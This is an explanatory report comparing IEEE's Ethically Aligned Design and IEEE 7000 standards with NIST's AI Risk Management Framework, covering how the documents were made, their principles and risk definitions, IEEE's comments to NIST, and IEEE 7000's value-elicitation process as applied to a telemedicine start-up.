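# IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and 7000-series standards compared with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

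## The two bodies and the documents they issued

Ethically Aligned Design and the IEEE 7000 series are guidance on building AI and other automated systems with human values in view. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, began work on this guidance in 2016 and is still adding to it. The AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is guidance on how an organisation should manage the risks its AI systems create. Both bodies address much the same harms, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and unsafe failures. Under IEEE's guidance, a design team identifies the human values a product affects and turns them into engineering requirements. NIST lists the outcomes an organisation should reach and lets it choose the method.

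### IEEE, its Standards Association and NIST

IEEE is a membership body that publishes journals, runs conferences and issues technical standards. In 2019 it had more than 420,000 members in over 160 countries, according to the First Edition of its *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD). Its standards unit, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), had over 1,900 active standards at that time and another 650 in development. Most of these standards deal with whether equipment works, connects and stays safe. The best known is probably 802.11, or Wi-Fi (Winfield, 2016).

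IEEE-USA is a separate arm of IEEE focused on its American members and US public policy. It publishes policy papers and does not write the standards, though it does recommend them to policymakers. In one submission, it put forward IEEE's project on algorithmic bias as a possible "roadmap for fair AI development".

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce (NIST, 2023). It develops measurement methods and technical guidance. It is not a regulator and cannot penalise a company for ignoring the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF).

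### Standards, recommended practices, guides and frameworks

IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* gives these terms fixed meanings. A standard contains mandatory requirements, usually marked by the verb "shall". A recommended practice sets out the procedures that IEEE prefers, usually with "should". A guide offers alternative approaches to good practice without clearly recommending one. IEEE can also issue any of these as a trial-use document, which stays in effect for at most three years. Everyday usage is looser, and the summary of IEEE (2020) calls 7010, its text on human well-being, "this standard", although the title reads "Recommended Practice".

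The requirements are "mandatory" only for an organisation that has chosen to follow the standard and wants to say that it does. The notices in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of IEEE 7000, describe use of an IEEE standard as "wholly voluntary". A law or a contract can make it compulsory. IEEE expects public authorities to refer to its standards in laws and regulations, and a buyer can write one into the terms of a purchase. Following a standard is not the same as obeying the law on the same subject, and IEEE warns users to check their legal duties separately.

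In the same notices, IEEE says that it administers the process but does not independently test the information in its standards, or "the soundness of any judgments" in them. This hardly matters for a standard on radio signals, because any competent laboratory can check the figures, but no laboratory can check a standard on how engineers should identify and rank human values. The authority of such a standard rests largely on the agreement of the people who drafted it and voted for it, so it matters who they were and how they voted.

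EAD falls outside IEEE's classification. It is a guideline in the ordinary sense, a body of advice, and it came out of IEEE SA's Industry Connections programme, which lets groups work together on a subject without drafting a formal standard. Its opening pages carry a notice that the views are those of the contributors and not necessarily IEEE's official policy. NIST calls the AI RMF a framework, and in its release notice NIST (2023) described it as "a guidance document for voluntary use". The text sets out outcomes for an organisation to work towards but no requirements that it must meet.

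### From the Global Initiative to IEEE 7000

IEEE SA launched its Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems in early 2016. Winfield, who co-chaired one of its committees, recalled a demanding timetable, with most meetings held by telephone and one in The Hague at the end of August. Anyone who cared about the issues could ask to join, and participants included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and some diplomats. Winfield estimated that about 40 per cent were women and thought it should have been half.

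IEEE published Version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016 as a request for input. Over one hundred people contributed to its eight sections, which ranged from personal data to autonomous weapons and the safety of future superintelligent systems. Readers sent more than two hundred pages of comments. Version 2 followed in December 2017 with five new sections and drew over three hundred pages of comments. Both drafts offered only "candidate recommendations" because the committees were still weighing their options.

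The First Edition of 2019 dropped the word "candidate". By IEEE's count, more than a thousand experts had taken part by then. IEEE SA's Board of Governors endorsed the result and offered it to businesses, governments and the public for consideration. The document's eleven chapters begin with eight general principles and then cover fields such as law, policy and well-being. Ethically Aligned Design uses "autonomous and intelligent systems" instead of "AI", which its contributors considered too vague, so a search for "AI" will miss most of its content.

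IEEE says it left three chapters out of the First Edition "for timing reasons". They covered autonomous weapons, extended reality (virtual and augmented reality) and the safety of artificial general intelligence. The 2016 draft of EAD has a section on the most capable AI systems, but the edition that IEEE endorsed has no chapter on them.

The Initiative's second aim was to propose formal standards. The first was P7000, a model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design; the "P" marks a project that IEEE has not yet approved as a standard. IEEE SA authorised the project on 30 June 2016 (IEEE, 2021), more than five months before the first draft of EAD came out. IEEE 7000 therefore developed alongside EAD, out of the same Initiative, and was not an application of the finished document.

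By 2019 the list had grown to fourteen projects, numbered 7000 to 7013, and at least nine have since become published documents. IEEE SA's Standards Board approved IEEE 7000 on 16 June 2021, and IEEE published it on 15 September. In November 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted it under a fast-track procedure as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, part of an existing series on managing the life cycle of systems and software. Both editions contain the same IEEE text, so a reader needs only one.

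The Initiative continued after 2019. mystandards.biz's *IEEE* catalogue lists a March 2022 report on diversity, inclusion and accessibility in extended reality, one of the subjects left out of the First Edition. IEEE SA's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)*, an overview page that was online in April 2026, still includes the Initiative among the communities open to new participants. The page also lists training courses, a certification programme and many standards, but no further editions of EAD, though its contributors had expected them. The work has continued through new standards instead. IEEE SA's *IEEE P7014.1 Working Group*, a page for volunteers drafting a recommended practice on AI that imitates empathy, places the whole 7000 series under the Initiative and describes EAD as its founding document. IEEE published the recommended practice in June 2026.

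IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance Includes Impactful Contributions* credits EAD with a wider influence, including on the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on parts of the United Nations' Global Digital Compact. This is IEEE's own account of EAD's influence on other bodies' documents, and it includes little about what engineers built.

### How IEEE makes and revises a standard

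An IEEE standard starts as a project proposal, which the Standards Board must authorise. A working group of volunteers then drafts the text. They receive no pay from IEEE and need not be members. When the group has agreed on a draft, it goes to the standards committee responsible for the field (for IEEE 7000, the IEEE Computer Society's software and systems engineering committee) and then to a ballot.

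IEEE (2023) states in its development principles that people who expressed an interest in a standard can vote on it even if they took no part in drafting it. The group of voters must be balanced so that no one interest dominates. According to IEEE SA's answers to common questions, at least 75 per cent of the group must return a vote, and if too few do, the ballot can stay open for up to 60 more days. Approval also requires at least 75 per cent in favour. Even when a standard reaches that level, the drafters must consider every negative vote that comes with comments.

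A review committee then examines the file and advises the Standards Board. According to IEEE SA's *Gaining the Final Approval*, the committee checks whether the drafters followed the procedure but does not judge the technical content, which is the voters' responsibility. After the Board approves the standard, a professional editor corrects the language and IEEE publishes it.

The names of the people who developed and voted on IEEE 7000 are on record. The working group had 43 members at completion. Ali Hessami chaired it, and Sarah Spiekermann, whose design method underlies the standard, was vice chair. The balloting group had 77 members, 18 of whom were also in the working group, so roughly three-quarters of the voters came from outside the working group as it stood at the end. That is reasonable independence for a text whose soundness IEEE does not itself vouch for, but the voters chose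 to take part and are not a representative sample of the people affected by the systems the standard covers.

IEEE reviews every standard at least once every ten years. A review can lead to a revision, which replaces the whole text. Drafters can also change part of a standard at any time through an amendment, while a corrigendum only corrects errors. A standard that goes ten years without revision becomes inactive, and IEEE cautions that its text no longer fully reflects the state of the art. IEEE 7000 reaches that limit in 2031. IEEE lists no active project for the working group that wrote it, so the 2021 text will probably stand for now.

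### How NIST wrote the AI RMF

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress instructed NIST to develop the framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). NIST's own timeline, *AI RMF Development* (2021), begins with a request for information on 29 July 2021 and a workshop that October. A concept paper followed on 13 December. NIST issued two drafts in 2022, took written comments on both and held a workshop on each, in March and in October. IEEE was among the organisations that sent comments. NIST published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

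NIST developed the AI RMF in 18 months, while IEEE 7000 took more than five years, partly because NIST did not have to win a vote. NIST consulted widely and calls the process "consensus-driven", but it decided what to keep from the comments and when the text was ready. It can also change the framework easily. At the launch, NIST announced that it would update the AI RMF periodically, and a revision is now under way.

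NIST released version 1.0 with a draft of the Playbook, a companion that suggests ways to reach each outcome, and completed the Playbook on 30 March 2023. It also published a roadmap for future work and the first crosswalks, tables that match parts of the AI RMF to parts of other standards and official documents.

### Cost and access

IEEE normally sells its standards, singly or by subscription. But in January 2023 it made a selection of its AI ethics and governance standards free through its GET program (IEEE, 2023). Hong counted seven standards at launch, including IEEE 7000, in *Engineers Launch Free Access to AI Ethics and Governance Standards*. IEEE has since added others.

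The free texts in the series now include IEEE 7000 itself, 7001 (2021) on transparency, 7002 (2022) on data privacy, 7003 (2025) on algorithmic bias, 7005 on employers' handling of staff data, 7007 (2021) on formal vocabularies for robotics, 7010 on well-being, 7012 (2026) on machine-readable privacy terms, and 7014 (2024) on emulated empathy.

The most important exception for safety is IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design. IEEE (2024) does not mention free access in its entry for the standard, and a reseller charges 86 US dollars for the 45-page document. The same reseller charges 84 dollars for the June 2026 recommended practice, IEEE 7014.1 (2026).

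The shop that offers IEEE 7000 free under its IEEE number also lists IEEE's 2021 text at 98 dollars. The international edition costs more still, and New Zealand's standards body sells the 2022 ISO/IEC/IEEE version for 386 New Zealand dollars. The free copies are for personal use, as IEEE SA's *IEEE P7014 Working Group* specifies for 7014, and IEEE charges licensing fees for photocopying parts of a standard within a company. EAD has a Creative Commons licence that permits non-commercial reuse. NIST offers the AI RMF free on its website.

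The table lists the main documents. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is for organisations that build, deploy or use AI, while IEEE 7000 is for organisations developing a product or service, whether or not it involves AI.

| Document | Date | Kind | Length | Price or access | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, First Edition | 2019 | Guidance | 291 pages | Free, non-commercial licence | Technologists, educators, policymakers |
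| IEEE 7000 | 15 September 2021 | Standard | 82 pages | Free through the GET program | Organisations of any size that are developing or revising a product or service |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 | November 2022 | International standard, same text as IEEE 7000 | 69 pages in the ISO edition | 386 New Zealand dollars | As for IEEE 7000 |
| AI RMF 1.0 | 26 January 2023 | Framework | 48 pages | Free | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems |

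## Deciding what counts as a risk

An organisation using either body's guidance first has to decide which possible harms to look for. IEEE starts from principles that every system should follow, so any breach of a principle is a concern. NIST starts from a definition of risk and then names the properties that make an AI system trustworthy. The results overlap considerably, but a product can do well on most of NIST's properties and still breach several of IEEE's principles. IEEE raised this difference with NIST twice while NIST was writing the framework.

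### IEEE's eight principles

In EAD, IEEE sets out eight general principles, which it calls "imperatives". They cover a system's whole life, from design to decommissioning. Some address "creators", who design and make a system, and others also address "operators", who run it. In shortened form they are:

1. Human rights: creators and operators respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
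2. Well-being: creators treat an increase in human well-being as a primary measure of success.
3. Data agency: creators give people the means to access and securely share their data, so that they keep control of their identity.
4. Effectiveness: creators and operators provide evidence that the system works and suits its purpose.
5. Transparency: people can always discover the basis of a particular decision.
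6. Accountability: creators and operators can give an unambiguous rationale for the system's decisions.
7. Awareness of misuse: creators guard against all potential misuses and risks in operation.
8. Competence: creators specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation requires, and operators make sure they have it.

Effectiveness and competence are familiar engineering duties, but human rights and well-being concern what the technology is for, and on these IEEE takes positions that a company might resist. It puts benefits to humanity and the natural environment ahead of "commercial and other considerations". It wants systems to remain subordinate to human judgment and control. It points out that a product can be legal, profitable and safe to use without contributing anything to well-being. IEEE later wrote a separate document on well-being, IEEE 7010.

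How much a developer can do alone varies by principle. An engineering team could start immediately on everything IEEE recommends under effectiveness. IEEE asks creators to define metrics that show whether a system meets its objectives, follows the relevant standards and stays within risk tolerances. Users, safety certifiers and regulators should be able to obtain the results easily. If the results come from a sample, creators should report the sampling error, for example as a confidence interval. They should also tell operators how to interpret and respond to results, and design the system so that results from many deployments can be combined. A maker of driverless cars, for instance, would produce figures for each vehicle and for the whole fleet.

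Data agency is harder for a single developer to achieve. IEEE argues that consent to long, unreadable terms is hardly consent, and that compliance with existing consent rules does not protect people's control over their information. It asks organisations, including governments, to explore, test and implement tools that let each person appoint a software agent to decide, case by case, who may process which data and for what purpose. A developer can build a product that accepts instructions from such an agent, but this achieves little until other companies accept them too. IEEE therefore listed two standards projects under this principle, P7006 on personal AI agents and P7012, now IEEE 7012, on machine-readable privacy terms.

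### NIST's definition of risk

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a "composite measure" of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST does not say how to combine the two. Many organisations multiply them, which can give very different risks the same score. Suppose one failure in a hospital's system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1 million dollars, and another has a 50 per cent chance of causing a loss of 20,000 dollars. Both score 10,000 dollars, though few hospitals would treat them alike. NIST partly corrects this by giving the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death.

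The consequences can be good or bad, and NIST wants organisations to look for benefits as well as harms. It sorts the harms into three groups:

- Harm to people includes damage to an individual's rights, safety or economic opportunity, discrimination against a group, and damage to democratic participation or access to education.
- Harm to organisations includes disrupted operations, security breaches, financial loss and a damaged reputation.
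- Harm to ecosystems includes damage to the natural environment and also to large connected systems such as global finance and supply chains.

The categories are broad, but the examples are incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, told NIST that the second draft's examples of harm to individuals omitted damage to a person's reputation from false statements generated by an AI system. The final version still lists reputation only under harm to organisations.

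NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Laws, regulators and industry guidelines may set limits, and where they do not, the organisation should define a "reasonable" risk tolerance. The one exception is that development and deployment should stop if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, and should not resume until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Even then, the organisation itself normally judges whether its system has reached that point.

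### The seven trustworthiness characteristics

NIST names seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system is valid and reliable if it does what its intended use requires and keeps doing so. It is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. A trustworthy system is also secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and "fair with harmful bias managed". NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all of them. It also distinguishes transparency, which can show what happened in a system, from explainability, which can show how the system reached a decision, and interpretability, which can show why it did so and what the result means for the user.

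These characteristics mainly serve to reduce risk. NIST warns that neglecting them can increase the probability and magnitude of negative consequences. In EAD, by contrast, the principles describe what a team is trying to protect. If a company takes away people's control over their data, it has breached the data agency principle even if nobody can identify an event or measure the loss. An organisation using NIST's definition can count the same conduct as a risk, but it has to describe a consequence and estimate how likely it is.

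NIST accepts that the characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can in turn affect fairness. Measurement can reveal such a conflict, but NIST says that the resolution depends on the "values at play" in the context. It asks organisations to resolve the conflict transparently and to be able to justify the result, but it does not give them a procedure for identifying the values at play.

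### Comparing the lists

The table matches each EAD principle with the closest NIST characteristic. NIST also gives organisations numbered outcomes to aim for, under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A few of these outcomes fill gaps where the two lists don't match.

| EAD principle | Closest match in the AI RMF | What only EAD has |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | No characteristic, but NIST counts damage to rights as a harm | Respect for international human rights as a condition for every system |
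| Well-being | No characteristic | Greater well-being as a primary measure of success |
| Data agency | Privacy-enhanced | Personal control over each use of one's data |
| Effectiveness | Valid and reliable | Little |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Little |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | A register showing who is legally responsible |
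| Awareness of misuse | Secure and resilient | Public education about misuse |
| Competence | No characteristic, but outcome MAP 3.4 covers operators' proficiency | A duty on creators to specify the skills needed |
| No separate principle | Safe | |
| No separate principle | Fair with harmful bias managed | |

The main weakness of IEEE's list, shown in the last two rows, is that neither safety nor fairness has its own principle. Safety comes up under several principles, including human rights and competence, and a team could derive a duty not to discriminate from the human rights treaties that IEEE cites. But a team that used the eight headings as a checklist could finish without comparing its system's error rates for men and women, a test that would be hard to miss under NIST's list.

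NIST's list of seven characteristics has little on whether a system is worth building, and a harmful product could have most of them. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST does ask organisations to consider whether AI is an "appropriate or necessary tool" for the purpose, and to weigh costs and benefits with advice from a broad range of interested parties.

### What IEEE told NIST in 2021

The IEEE Standards Association (2021) answered NIST's request for information on 13 September, before NIST had published any draft, and called AI risks "largely ethical, hence societal". It argued that a company cannot manage such risks alone, because they depend on context and managing them requires consulting the people with a stake in the system. Cybersecurity and safety already had standards and a place in most companies' risk management, but the Association thought ethics was unlikely to receive any systematic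 treatment.

The Association also doubted that companies would report such risks voluntarily, observing that many organisations have no incentive to do so. It compared adopting AI to outsourcing or moving work abroad, since all three affect jobs and working conditions.

NIST had asked which principles it should consider besides transparency, fairness and accountability. Three of the IEEE Standards Association's suggestions were:

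- Human dignity, which people can lose when a system coerces, manipulates or deceives them or takes away their autonomy.
- Power and empowerment, because possession of an AI system can leave a population with much less power even if the system is transparent, fair and accountable.
- Legal responsibility, which should exist at every stage of a system's life and extend to designers, manufacturers, operators and owners, among others.

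The Association repeated much the same list of recommendations under four different questions in its submission, including one about recruiting skilled staff. Its most original point is about power. For example, it argued that a face-recognition system that identifies people of every race accurately could still produce "vast social control by a small minority".

### A worked example: accurate face recognition

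Suppose a city connects a face-recognition system to all its street cameras. In tests, the system's error rate is equally low for every ethnic group. The supplier publishes the algorithm, and a named official is accountable for every search. Six people in the mayor's office can look up where any resident has been.

A team checking the system against NIST's seven characteristics would find little wrong with its validity, security, transparency or explainability. NIST defines safety in terms of life, health, property and the environment, which leaves out political control. The system passes the usual tests for bias, although NIST cautions that a system with little bias can still be unfair and can worsen existing disparities. The team would see a clear privacy problem, because NIST's description of privacy includes freedom from intrusion and limits on observation. The city might respond by encrypting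 the images and deleting them after a month, but the six officials could still search the past month's movements.

The team would do better to use NIST's three groups of harm, under which it should record damage to civil liberties and democratic participation. The city would then compare this damage with its own risk tolerance. But the same six officials, or people who answer to them, may set that tolerance, and NIST's definition of risk doesn't prevent this.

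A team using EAD would also find no problem with effectiveness, transparency, accountability or competence, but it would find serious problems under three other principles. Constant tracking threatens residents' freedoms and privacy, which come under human rights. It can also reduce their autonomy, which IEEE counts as part of well-being. Residents have no say over who processes images of their faces, so the city has breached the data agency principle. The awareness of misuse principle is less helpful, because searches by the mayor's office may be what the city bought the system for.

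None of the eight principles mentions the concentration of power. The closest statement is in an earlier chapter, where IEEE says that advances should serve all people "rather than benefiting solely small groups". So the Standards Association was asking NIST for something IEEE's own guidance covers only in passing. EAD would help the team notice the problem sooner and in more ways, but its principles set no threshold for stopping the project. NIST does tell organisations to stop when they judge the risk unacceptable.

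### What the two IEEE bodies asked for in 2022

IEEE-USA's *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* is a joint letter of 26 April 2022 on NIST's first draft. IEEE-USA and the Standards Association made different requests in separate attachments.

IEEE-USA was mainly concerned with how strictly organisations should treat the most serious systems. It wanted NIST to restore implementation tiers, which NIST had considered in its concept paper and then left out. In IEEE-USA's version, systems that affect human life, well-being and liberty would receive the highest level of risk management, and systems that affect substantial opportunities would receive a lower one. It also suggested red lines for technologies that could have severe and lasting effects on society. Its other requests included separate evaluation of general-purpose AI systems, and disclosure when a system pursues goals that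 conflict with its user's. IEEE-USA objected that NIST's stakeholder diagram placed people subject to an AI system's decisions among the general public.

The Standards Association called NIST's definition of risk "too narrow". It asked NIST to consider severity, opportunity cost, and the possibility that allowing a system to exist at all is a risk. It wanted environmental sustainability to be a basic part of the framework. It also wanted decommissioning to be a formal stage of the life cycle, since other systems and society may depend on an AI system by the time its owner switches it off. One comment asked NIST to include ethical values among the things at risk, alongside people and organisations, and another asked it to move privacy out of a list of "socio-technical characteristics" because "Privacy is an ethical value."

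The next table compares the main requests from both submissions with the final text of the AI RMF.

| Request | Made by | AI RMF 1.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Standards Association, 2021 | Appears once, in the description of privacy | Partly met |
| Power over populations | Standards Association, 2021 | Absent, though NIST counts damage to civil liberties as a harm | Not met |
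| Legal responsibility | Standards Association, 2021 | Clear internal roles and executive responsibility (GOVERN 2), but no allocation of legal liability | Partly met |
| Ethical values as things at risk | Standards Association, 2022 | People, organisations, society and the environment can suffer harm; values are not on the list | Not met |
| Privacy as a value | Standards Association, 2022 | Remains a characteristic, but "privacy values" should guide design | Partly met |
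| Severity | Standards Association, 2022 | Part of the definition of risk | Met |
| Environmental harm | Standards Association, 2022 | Part of the definition of harm, with an outcome of its own (MEASURE 2.12) | Met |
| Opportunity cost | Standards Association, 2022 | Not named, but organisations consider benefits, costs and non-AI alternatives | Partly met |
| Red lines | Both | Stop when risk is unacceptable; no list of forbidden uses | Partly met |
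| Decommissioning | Standards Association, 2022 | An outcome on safe phasing out (GOVERN 1.7), but no separate life-cycle stage | Partly met |
| Implementation tiers | IEEE-USA, 2022 | Absent | Not met |
| Affected people separate from the general public | IEEE-USA, 2022 | A separate group | Met |
| Evaluation of general-purpose systems | IEEE-USA, 2022 | Monitoring of pre-trained models (MANAGE 3.2), but no separate evaluation | Partly met |
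| Disclosure of conflicting goals | IEEE-USA, 2022 | Absent | Not met |

The three requests that NIST met in full concern how bad a harm is and who or what suffers it, and they fit easily into its existing approach. Listing values as things at risk, or treating power as a concern in itself, would have changed that approach. Tiers and firm red lines would have required NIST to decide how serious certain uses are, which it left to organisations.

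Some of what IEEE requested was already in NIST's text before IEEE commented, so a match between a request and the final version does not show that IEEE brought about the change. In the initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), risk already depended on both the likelihood of an event and its adverse impacts. The same draft said that in some cases the question is whether an organisation should design, develop or deploy a system "at all". The final version has no such sentence, but it does tell organisations to decide early whether to proceed.

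In notes on the initial draft, Chris McClean of the technology consultancy Avanade wrote that AI projects use a lot of energy, and suggested treating this as a known cost instead of a potential risk. This is a good objection to any definition of risk based on probability. A data centre's electricity use is certain, so an organisation that looks only for things that might go wrong could leave it out.

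McClean also objected to calling privacy a characteristic. By August, the second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) had replaced the three lists of technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles with a single list of seven. Commenters from UC Berkeley welcomed the end of a "confusing" split, but McClean still objected that privacy "is a human right, not a technical capability". The Standards Association had made nearly the same point in April. The single list removed the label that both had criticised, but also the separate list of principles, where the Association had wanted to move privacy.

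NIST may remove the framework's environmental material. In a notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency says that a July 2025 White House plan tasked it with removing references to climate change, among other subjects, from the framework. Version 1.0 refers to environmental impact and sustainability but does not use the phrase "climate change", so there is some doubt about what the current revision will delete.

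### Whether lists of principles change practice

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Medicine also relies on a few broad principles, but doctors have a duty to put patients' interests first, a long professional tradition, and tested methods for applying the principles, and they face legal and professional penalties if they fail. Mittelstadt found that AI development lacked all four. Companies can therefore agree on a principle such as fairness without agreeing on what it requires, and may face no consequences if they ignore it.

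EAD's wording partly supports this objection. It asks developers to guard against "all potential misuses" of a product, which no developer can do. IEEE also asks for an unambiguous rationale for a system's decisions, although it accepts in the same chapter that some tasks "may defy simple explanation". An engineer cannot fully satisfy either principle as written, so someone has to decide how much effort is enough, and the principles give no guidance on that.

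IEEE answers that it never meant the principles to work alone, since the Initiative also set out to propose standards. The First Edition recommends new standards with "measurable, testable levels" of transparency, and names P7001 as one that IEEE developed in response. IEEE had also begun work on IEEE 7000 three years before Mittelstadt's article, so it was already working on the problem he described.

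This answers only part of the objection. A process standard gives engineers a method, one of the four things Mittelstadt found missing, but publishing a method does not prove that it works. A voluntary standard also does not by itself oblige a company to put the people affected by its products first, or penalise it for failing them.

NIST's framework is open to the same criticism, and NIST concedes much of it. NIST says that using the AI RMF will not by itself create the accountability, culture or incentives that effective risk management needs, and it left evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work. The framework's numbered outcomes are more specific than a list of principles, but an organisation still has to work out how to reach them. For example, MAP 1.6 calls for system requirements such as "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". In the April 2022 letter,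 the Standards Association had recommended arriving at such requirements by the method in IEEE 7000, in which engineers find out which ethical values matter to stakeholders in a particular context and then analyse the risks to those values.

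## Finding and ranking the values at stake under IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000 gives a project team a procedure for identifying the values a product affects, in the setting where people will use it, and for deciding which matter most. Unlike EAD, it has no list of principles that every system must respect. IEEE states in the opening clause that the processes "do not prescribe what is ethical and what is unethical". It adds that following them cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the outcome depends on the choices of the people who use the standard.

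The standard has five processes. In the numbering of the ISO/IEC/IEEE edition, they are:

- Concept of Operations and Context Exploration (clause 7): the team describes the planned system, its surroundings and the people it will affect.
- Ethical Values Elicitation and Prioritization (clause 8): stakeholders identify the values at stake, and management ranks them.
- Ethical Requirements Definition (clause 9): the team turns the ranked values into requirements.
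- Ethical Risk-Based Design (clause 10): engineers design the system and add controls against threats to those requirements.
- Transparency Management (clause 11): the team records its decisions and shares them with stakeholders while the other work goes on.

Clauses 7 and 8 produce the ranked list of values on which the later work depends. The fullest public example is *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar, 2019), which applied a draft of the standard to the plans of an Austrian start-up it calls TM. A patient would fill in an online form, talk to one of TM's doctors by video, and receive a diagnosis, a sick note, a prescription or a referral. TM's selling point was its database of specialists whom other doctors had recommended. The researchers worked at the Vienna university institute where Spiekermann developed the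 method, so the case is a demonstration by the method's inventors.

### What an organisation needs before it starts

In the introduction to IEEE 7000, IEEE lists five conditions that an organisation's policies should support:

- The organisation is ready to involve a wide group of stakeholders.
- Projects have an open and inclusive culture.
- The organisation is committed to quality.
- Its top leaders are dedicated to ethical values.
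- It sets aside enough time and money to define ethical requirements.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, write that an organisation must meet these conditions. IEEE writes only that the standard "can be more easily applied" where such policies exist, and it does so in an introduction that is not formally part of the standard. A company with a secretive culture could therefore go through all five processes, though it would probably learn less from them.

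IEEE also defines roles for the project team. *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering* (Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer, 2024) adapts the standard for teams that build software in short cycles. The project's page *Roles in ethical-software-engineering (ESE)* covers eight of IEEE's roles: Top Management Champion, Senior Product Manager, Value Lead, Moderator, User Advocate, System Expert, Risk Lead and Transparency Manager. A small team would have to combine some of them. The page suggests that the product owner, who decides what the team builds next, could be Senior Product Manager, Risk Lead and User Advocate at once, but notes a possible conflict of goals. For example, the same person might have to meet the launch date and argue for delaying it.

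The Value Lead, the most unusual role, guides the team through the work on values and helps engineers, managers and stakeholders understand each other. IEEE specifies that the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics", because the whole team shares that responsibility. The job requires some moral philosophy, detailed knowledge of principles such as privacy, and a good grasp of how engineers develop systems. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, accept that the necessary education is still rare. They prefer a permanent team member to a consultant who leaves after the first release, because new problems can appear once people use the product.

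### The concept of operations and the suppliers

The team begins with a concept of operations, a broad outline in words or diagrams of what the organisation intends to run and how. It covers the system of interest, which includes the people, policies and incentives around the technology. TM's outline showed the stakeholders, the flow of data between them, the main processes and the technical parts.

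The team then describes the context of use, visiting the place where people will use the system where possible. They also imagine the product with a large share of its market, because some effects appear only at that scale. The TM researchers assumed that referrals would bring recommended specialists 30 to 40 per cent of their business. Being left out of the database could then ruin a doctor's practice, although a doctor could ignore a small start-up's database. The researchers also assumed that more than 10 per cent of patients would not speak German well enough to hold a conversation, a group that a team picturing only its typical customer would have missed.

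Ethical questions can come up as soon as the team writes down who sends which data to whom, before anyone has asked about values. For example, doctors rated other specialists for TM. Those specialists would probably expect the company to keep the ratings confidential and not make money from them, but TM might want to use them commercially.

Next, the team decides what counts as part of the system. TM planned to store health records with a cloud company and to use another firm's video software. If hackers broke into the cloud company, patients would blame TM. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore recommend that the analysis include at least all direct suppliers, and any others whose work could have ethical effects, especially those that handle personal data.

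Responsibility for a supplier means little unless the operator has some control over it. The method borrows four degrees of control from an existing systems engineering standard: virtual, collaborative, acknowledged and directed. In an acknowledged relationship, the partners stay independent but agree on shared aims and name people to look after those aims. In a directed one, a central operator manages the parts as a single system. Spiekermann and Winkler suggest testing for both by asking whether the operator can access the parts of the supplier's system it relies on.

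Spiekermann and colleagues rated TM's control over the cloud company high because TM had budgeted for regular audits and reviews of the contract. They rated its control over live video low because video providers offered only standard commercial terms. TM was looking for video software that it could buy outright and build into its own platform.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Direct stakeholders use or buy the system, and indirect stakeholders feel its effects without using it. The second group can include neighbourhoods, future generations, animals and the natural environment. A customer survey would not reach them, so the team looks for representatives, including non-governmental organisations and critics of the product. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend including representatives from each part of the world where the company plans to sell.

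For TM, the researchers named 20 stakeholders. The direct stakeholders included students who might want sick leave on the day of an exam, elderly people without internet access, and uninsured members of foreign minorities. Young doctors were indirect stakeholders because they had not yet earned the reputation needed to get into the database.

Critics who are invited must also be able to speak in front of a manager without fear. The method takes its rules for discussion from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, under which everyone takes part on equal terms, anyone can question a claim, and people can express their wishes and needs freely. Spiekermann and Winkler consider it possible for a company to pay its stakeholder representatives, but that company would have to work harder to meet these conditions.

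The TM case did not test any of this, because no patients, insurers or outside doctors took part. After a presentation by TM's chief executive, 18 pairs of students in a master's class on innovation management imagined what the stakeholders would think. Spiekermann and colleagues acknowledge this and list the people a real project should consult, from chronically ill patients to doctors who distrust video appointments. The case therefore shows how many concerns the questions can bring out of educated young people, but not whether an uninsured immigrant, for example, would have raised the same ones.

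### The questions that bring out values

Participants answer three questions about the system, each drawn from a theory in moral philosophy:

- Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences. What good and bad effects would the system have on direct and indirect stakeholders if many people used it?
- Virtue ethics is about character. What would the system do to people's character in the long term?
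- Duty ethics is about the principles that a person feels bound to follow. Which of the values affected are so important to the participants that they would want society to preserve them?

The team adds a fourth question if the system will operate in a culture with its own philosophical or spiritual tradition. Spiekermann and Winkler presented this step as a requirement of their method in 2020, but in their 2022 article they describe it as something that IEEE 7000 encourages.

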